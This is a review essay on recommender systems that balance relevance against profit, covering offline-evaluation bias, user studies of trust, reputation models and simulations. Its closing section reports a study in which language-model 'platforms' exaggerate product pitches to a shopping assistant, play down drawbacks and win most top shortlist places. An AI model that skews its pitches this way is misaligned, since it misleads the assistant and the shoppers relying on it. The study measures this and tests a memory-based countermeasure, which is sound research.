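Subscription services often measure engagement, such as time spent or number of visits, because they expect active customers to stay. But more activity can also be a bad sign. When a bug made results worse on Microsoft's search engine Bing, searches per user rose because people had to search more often to find what they wanted. At Netflix, so few customers cancel that it is hard to link a change in cancellations to a change in the algorithm. The company still estimated that personalisation and recommendations were worth over $1 billion a year.

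### Secret margins and invented data

Few academics can run such tests, and public datasets rarely contain the information they would need instead. Margins and negotiated commissions are trade secrets. A company may share them with a research partner, but then other researchers cannot repeat the experiment.

Researchers therefore invent the missing figures, as Jannach and Adomavicius did with film profits. Others have assigned films to providers at random, or treated the first company in a film's credits as its only provider, which greatly simplifies how the film industry divides its revenue. Abdollahpouri and colleagues note that such assumptions have no accepted standard. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about the same method because their assumptions differ. Charities may be a better source of real data, and the survey points to the public records of DonorsChoose,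 which raises money for school projects.

### The McNamara fallacy

*Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, which builds partly on the survey, argues that recommender research relies too heavily on numbers that are easy to collect. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary during much of the Vietnam War, had a reputation for the same mistake. Jannach and Bauer found 117 papers on recommenders at two leading AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, in 2018 and 2019. Over 92% relied only on offline experiments. At RecSys, almost three in four papers did.

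There are good reasons to use offline experiments, which are cheap, repeatable and usable for any kind of item. A field test may need millions of users to detect a half-percent change in revenue, and a bad algorithm can drive away real customers. Even Netflix uses offline experiments to decide which ideas to test live.

Jannach and Bauer reply that a convenient test is of limited use if it picks the wrong system. In one study of news recommendations, suggesting the most popular articles worked best in offline tests, but a method that adapted to each reader did much better on the live site. Jannach and Jugovac cite eight studies in which the most accurate model offline was not the most successful with real people, and three examples where offline results were a good guide. These counts show that a company cannot assume the model that does best offline will be best for its business, but they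 do not show how often offline tests fail, because surprising results may be easier to publish.

Adding more measures does not solve the problem by itself, because researchers often calculate the diversity or novelty of a list but seldom check whether users notice the difference or like it. Jannach and Bauer would limit offline experiments to questions those experiments can answer, such as whether an algorithm recommends the same popular items to everyone. They want researchers to combine offline experiments with user studies, field tests, and simulations of long-term effects.

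### How far practice has moved

In *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)*, Jannach, Said and colleagues (2024) checked the 65 papers on recommenders at SIGIR, a major information retrieval conference, from 2022 to 2024 and found that none was based on a user study. The earlier count covered different conferences, so comparing the two can't establish a trend, but the later count shows no sign of the change that Jannach and Bauer had called for.

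Jannach and colleagues partly blame incentives. Offline methods are fairly standard, whereas the designer of a user study may have to defend every detail to reviewers. Researchers can also choose the datasets, measures and competing methods that make a new algorithm look good. Several studies have found that older and simpler methods, when properly tuned, beat recent neural networks. Jannach and colleagues still consider offline tests useful for ruling out very poor models.

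Advice on evaluation has improved more than practice. Burke and colleagues set out a four-stage process: identify the stakeholders, ask what they value, turn those values into measures and, if necessary, combine the measures into an overall judgement. The stakeholders then check that the measures reflect their goals. To combine the measures, a platform could weight each one, or reject any system that falls below a minimum on any of them. The weights and minimums are choices about whose interests matter most, so Burke and colleagues want stakeholders to help set them. Their worked examples are hypothetical and do not show whether musicians and platforms would agree on the result.

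The 2026 studies measure more groups, but still without live users or providers. Buhayh and colleagues compared four rules for what happens to people's data when they switch recommenders. The rules differed in whether users could take their history with them and whether the old recommender kept a copy. Users with specialist tastes generally gained most under the two rules that prevented transfers, although the researchers had expected them to do worse if they had to leave their history behind. This is probably because, when transfers were allowed, mainstream users who tried the specialised recommender brought irrelevant histories with them, which made its suggestions less focused.

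No rule was consistently best for providers. In one test on the film data, specialist providers received 357% more clicks when the recommenders shared all user histories. With a different algorithm, the same rule reduced their clicks by 63%.

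## Whether customers stay when profit affects the ranking

A customer who stops trusting a platform's recommendations may ignore them or shop elsewhere. Abdollahpouri and colleagues therefore doubt that many businesses would benefit in the long run from recommending their most profitable items. They do not know how much weight a ranking can give to profit before customers react, because most of the research they reviewed looks only at the short term.

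The 2017 film simulation cannot show whether customers stay, because each user visits only once. Suppose a shop that ranks by relevance earns $1.00 per visit, and 90% of customers return after each visit. The average customer makes ten visits and brings in $10. Adding profit to the ranking raises earnings to $1.30 per visit but lowers the return rate to 85%. The average customer now makes 6.7 visits and brings in $8.67. A simulation of single visits would show a 30% gain, although the shop earns less from each customer overall. A fall in the return rate from 90% to 87% would cancel the gain.

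### Two studies with real people

For *Movie Recommender System for Profit Maximization* (2013), Azaria, Hassidim and colleagues recruited 215 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant picked 12 favourites from 120 popular films and then received ten recommendations. Some saw the top ten from a commercial recommender. Others saw ten films that a profit-aware algorithm had picked from both the top of the same ranking and further down.

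In the main experiment, each film had a random price between $0.99 and $8.99. The algorithm estimated the chance that somebody would agree to pay as

*p* = 0.82 − 0.05 ln(*r*/6) − 0.31 ln(*f*),

where *r* is the film's place in the original ranking and *f* is its price in dollars. It then multiplied this chance by the price and showed the ten films with the highest results. For a film in sixth place, the expected revenue is $0.81 at the lowest price, $1.61 at $4.99 and $1.25 at the highest, so the algorithm favoured mid-priced films.

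The profit-aware algorithm's lists earned an average of $1.71, compared with $1.33 for the ordinary lists, a gain of 29%. Participants rated the profit-aware lists 4.04 out of 5 and the ordinary lists 4.13, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, films had no price but differed in how much the company wanted to promote them, as when a subscription service pays less for some films than for others. The algorithm raised the company's gain by 57%. Satisfaction fell from 4.13 to 3.83, but this difference was also not statistically significant.

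The survey cites this study as evidence that revenue can rise without a significant loss of satisfaction. But the researchers divided the 215 people among seven groups, or about 31 in each if the groups were equal. If ratings had a standard deviation of one point, a comparison of two such groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 points, but could easily miss a real drop of 0.3. The ratings also responded only weakly to relevance. One group saw films spread evenly from 1st to 91st place in the original ranking and still rated their lists 3.77 on average.

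In the study by Azaria and colleagues, participants said whether they would pay for a film but didn't actually buy any. They had already seen more than half of the recommended films, and were keener to watch those again than ones they hadn't seen. Each person saw only one set of recommendations, so the study did not test repeated use, as the researchers acknowledge. They believe the gain would last because satisfaction and average prices hardly changed.

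Field tests avoid some of these problems, because customers spend their own money. *The impact of profit incentives on the relevance of online recommendations* (Panniello, Hill and Gorgoglione, 2016) reports a randomised field experiment that delivered recommendations by e-mail newsletter. Balancing relevance with profit increased purchases and did not affect trust. *Incorporating Profit Margins into Recommender Systems*, an earlier working paper by Panniello, Gorgoglione and colleagues (2014), compared a profit-based recommender with one that used only product content and customers' interests. The profit-based version earned more, while customers used the recommendations and bought products at the same rate. A questionnaire after the experiment found no significant difference in trust.

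This is the better evidence of the two, but it does not show that ranking by profit is always harmless. In the same questionnaire, customers who received more accurate and more diverse recommendations reported more trust, so a ranking that gave up much more accuracy for profit might have reduced trust. The questionnaire also does not show whether customers were still buying a year later.

Trust does seem to fall when recommendations are bad enough. Abdollahpouri and colleagues cite a 2013 study of malfunctioning personalised services, by Patrick Chau and colleagues, as evidence that irrelevant or unexpected suggestions can reduce trust. This is consistent with the newsletter experiment, because customers can easily spot a malfunction but may never notice that the hotel ranked first should have been third. Neither study shows how bad recommendations must be before customers start to lose trust.

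### When to give up profit for reputation

Hosanagar, Krishnan and Ma (2008), in *Recommended for You*, worked out mathematically when a company should sacrifice profit to protect its reputation. In their model, a shop recommends one product per visit to a customer who either trusts the recommender or does not. The recommendation makes either kind of customer more likely to buy the product, but it influences a trusting customer more. A trusting customer who does not buy the recommended product loses trust by the next visit, while a distrustful customer who buys it regains trust.

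Suppose the shop has two products, one more relevant and the other with a higher margin. It should recommend the high-margin product to a trusting customer if the margin is large enough to make up for the lower chance of a sale. With a distrustful customer, it may do better to recommend the relevant product even if this earns less now, because a purchase would restore trust. Hosanagar and colleagues conclude that companies should pursue profit when their reputation is high and rebuild their reputation when it is low.

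Restoring trust is worthwhile only under certain conditions. Let *h* be the factor by which a recommendation multiplies the odds that a trusting customer buys the product rather than nothing, and let *l* be the same factor for a distrustful customer. The shop values a dollar earned at the next visit at β dollars today. When one product is far more relevant and the other far more profitable, the shop should restore trust if

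*h* > (1 + β)*l*/β − 1/(β*l*).

With *l* = 1.5 and β = 0.9, *h* has to exceed 2.43. If the shop cares less about the future, with β = 0.5, *h* has to exceed 3.17. An impatient shop may therefore find it more profitable to leave its reputation low.

The policy also does little for the customer. Once trust returns, the shop goes back to recommending the high-margin product, which always leaves the customer worse off than recommending the relevant one. The model applies to products that people can judge before buying. It assumes that a single purchase can repair the shop's reputation and that customers never leave for good. If some did, recommending the high-margin product would be riskier than the model implies.

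### A thousand rounds of recommendations

In *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems*, Ghanem, Leitner and Jannach (2022) simulated a film service on which trust changes gradually. They based its 610 customers on real MovieLens users and gave each of 9,742 films a random profit between 0 and 5. The simulation ran for 1,000 rounds. In each round, every customer received ten recommendations and went through the same steps:

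1. The customer decides whether to buy a film. If there is no social media, the chance of buying equals the customer's trust, a number from 0 to 1.
2. A customer who buys picks one of the ten films, most often one near the top of the list.
3. The customer compares the film with what they expected. In the main runs, they expect it to be better than 75% of the films they have not yet bought. Their enjoyment is the predicted rating plus a small random error.
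4. The software squares the gap between enjoyment and expectation, and adds the result to a tally of good or bad experiences. Trust is the good tally divided by the sum of the two.

For example, a customer with a good tally of 30 and a bad tally of 10 has a trust of 0.75. A film one star below expectations adds 1 to the bad tally and lowers trust to 0.73. A film two stars below adds 4 instead and lowers it to 0.68. Customers with little trust rarely buy, so they have few good experiences that could raise it again, whereas in the 2008 model one purchase was enough.

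Four of the five strategies ranked films by ω × predicted rating + (1 − ω) × profit, with different values of the weight ω. The fifth recommended the most popular films. Without social media, the results were:

| Strategy | ω | Customers' trust | Total profit compared with relevance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 1 | Rose to 0.80–0.85 | – |
| Mostly relevance | 0.9 | Rose to 0.80–0.85 | About 20% higher |
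| Equal weights | 0.5 | Declined over the long run | About 20% higher |
| Profit only | 0 | Fell almost immediately | About 26% lower |
| Most popular films | – | Rose to about 0.62, then declined | Lower |

At first, the profit-only and equal-weights strategies earned the most. Their earnings per round then fell as disappointed customers bought less, while those of the two strategies that favoured relevance rose. The mostly-relevance and equal-weights strategies finished with similar totals, but by then the equal-weights strategy was earning less per round and would probably have fallen behind in a longer run. Ghanem and colleagues therefore advise companies to monitor how often customers buy as well as total profit.

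Customers affect one another through social media. After a purchase they sometimes post a thumbs up or thumbs down, most often when the experience was very good or very bad. The platform's reputation is the share of posts that are positive. A customer's chance of buying starts at their own trust and moves towards the average of trust and reputation, by at most a set limit. For example, if trust is 0.8 and reputation is 0.4, the average is 0.6. The chance of buying falls to 0.7 if the limit is 0.1, and to 0.6 if the limit is 0.5.

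The mostly-relevance strategy kept its lead of about 20% over the relevance-only strategy, however much customers relied on social media. The equal-weights strategy's lead shrank from about 15% at the lowest limit (0.05) to 9% at the highest (0.5). Higher customer expectations had a similar effect. When customers expected a film to be better than 95% of those available, the mostly-relevance strategy earned more in total than the equal-weights strategy.

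It is less clear how much a company would lose by ranking on profit alone. The paper reports a loss of 26% without social media, 8% when customers rely on it slightly and 17% when they rely on it heavily. These figures do not fit its conclusion that social media makes the loss worse.

The 20% gain depends heavily on profits being assigned at random. With thousands of films to choose from, a customer will like many of them almost equally, and some of those happen to be very profitable. At ω = 0.9, a film with a predicted rating of 4.4 and a profit of 4 scores 4.36, ahead of a film with a predicted rating of 4.6 and a profit of 1, which scores 4.24. The customer loses only 0.2 stars in predicted rating. If the films people liked best also cost the service the most in royalties, as new releases might, the same extra profit would require a larger loss of relevance.

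Other assumptions affect how the strategies compare. Because enjoyment closely follows the predicted rating, ranking by relevance works better than it would with less accurate predictions. The company also never changes its strategy, whereas a real one might put less weight on profit when sales drop. However, the profit-heavy strategies look safer than they would be in a competitive market, because customers can buy less but cannot leave, and they have no rival service to join.

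### Telling customers about the ranking

Customers may react differently once they know that profit affects what they see. In the second film experiment, participants could not see how much the company wanted to promote each film, and Azaria and colleagues concede that users might be irritated if they found out. Jannach and Zanker (2022) argue in *Value and Impact of Recommender Systems* that suspicion of deliberate bias would undermine trust. They say this is why research on such bias is missing or unreported, though the newsletter experiment is a partial exception.

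Online shops often label an item "sponsored" or "promoted" when it appears for commercial reasons. This works when a shop inserts a paid item into a list otherwise ranked by relevance. It works less well when profit is part of every item's score, because every item would qualify for the label, and labelling them all would not help customers choose. For example, if profit moves a film from third place to first, the two films above it each drop a place, so profit affects all three positions even though only one film rose.

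Abdollahpouri and colleagues regard explaining such recommendations as an open problem. An honest explanation has to cover several parties' interests, and customers may object to learning that someone else's interests counted against their own. Explanations also make people more likely to accept a recommendation, which gives platforms a reason to mention only the favorable factors. For example, a platform can truthfully say "Because you liked this director" about a film it ranked first for its profit margin. Spotify's help-page notice avoids that problem, but it does not tell listeners which songs benefited.

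### What Netflix measured

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much Netflix would lose if its recommendations were less relevant. The researchers, nearly all of them Netflix employees, used the viewing histories of two million people in the United States, who could choose from about 7,000 films and series. Their model predicts what a person will watch on a given day, if anything, and how much a recommendation adds to a title's appeal. It assumes that, after accounting for what Netflix knows about a viewer, the remaining differences in what the service shows are effectively random. The researchers checked the model against an experiment that randomly varied how prominently Netflix recommended different categories. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the experiment's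 results.

According to the model, returning to matrix factorisation, which Netflix used a decade earlier, would reduce engagement by 4%. Recommending the most popular titles would reduce it by 12%, and recommending titles at random by 16%. The first two changes would also make viewing much less diverse.

Even random recommendations would reduce engagement by less than a fifth, perhaps because people can still search for titles and continue series they have started. None of the alternative rankings included profit, and viewers in the model can skip a day but cannot cancel their subscriptions, so this result does not show that Netflix could give profit a small weight with little loss. Zielnicki and colleagues use engagement and diversity as stand-ins for retention because earlier research found that both correlate with it. They make no precise claims about how much the recommendations are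 worth to users. They also do not measure trust, which could decline for some time before people watch less.

### When an AI assistant compares platforms

Customers could switch platforms more easily if software compared the offers for them. In *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which shoppers tell an AI assistant what they need before choosing a shop. The assistant sends the request to several platforms, and each offers one product with a written pitch. The assistant ranks the best offers in a shortlist, and the shopper buys one of them or nothing. Language models act as the shoppers, the assistant and the platforms, using Amazon review histories for musical instruments, video games and sports equipment. For each shopper, the researchers set aside one product that the real reviewer had rated highly and tracked whether the simulated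 shopper found it.

That product was among the candidates about a fifth of the time when shoppers had to pick a platform first, and almost nine times out of ten when the assistant queried every platform. But as more platforms joined, the product became less likely to reach the shortlist or to sell, because more offers competed for the same few places.

Some platforms exaggerated, praising their products confidently and playing down the drawbacks without inventing facts. They made a third of the offers but took 73% to 78% of the first places. The researchers then let the assistant record how each platform's earlier pitches compared with the shopper's reviews after purchase. The exaggerators' share of first places fell to between 36% and 41%, and shoppers bought the set-aside product more often.

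In the simulation by Ghanem and colleagues, a disappointed customer could only buy less from the same company. In the one by Hong and colleagues, the customer's assistant can give the next sale to a competitor, so a platform that offers a profitable second-best product could lose the customer much sooner. However, Hong and colleagues tested exaggerated pitches, not rankings that favour profit. Their results also suggest that comparing platforms is not enough to protect shoppers, since the exaggerators did best when the assistant had no memory of past purchases. Even an assistant with a memory learns only from its own user's purchases, so a platform can still mislead every new customer once.
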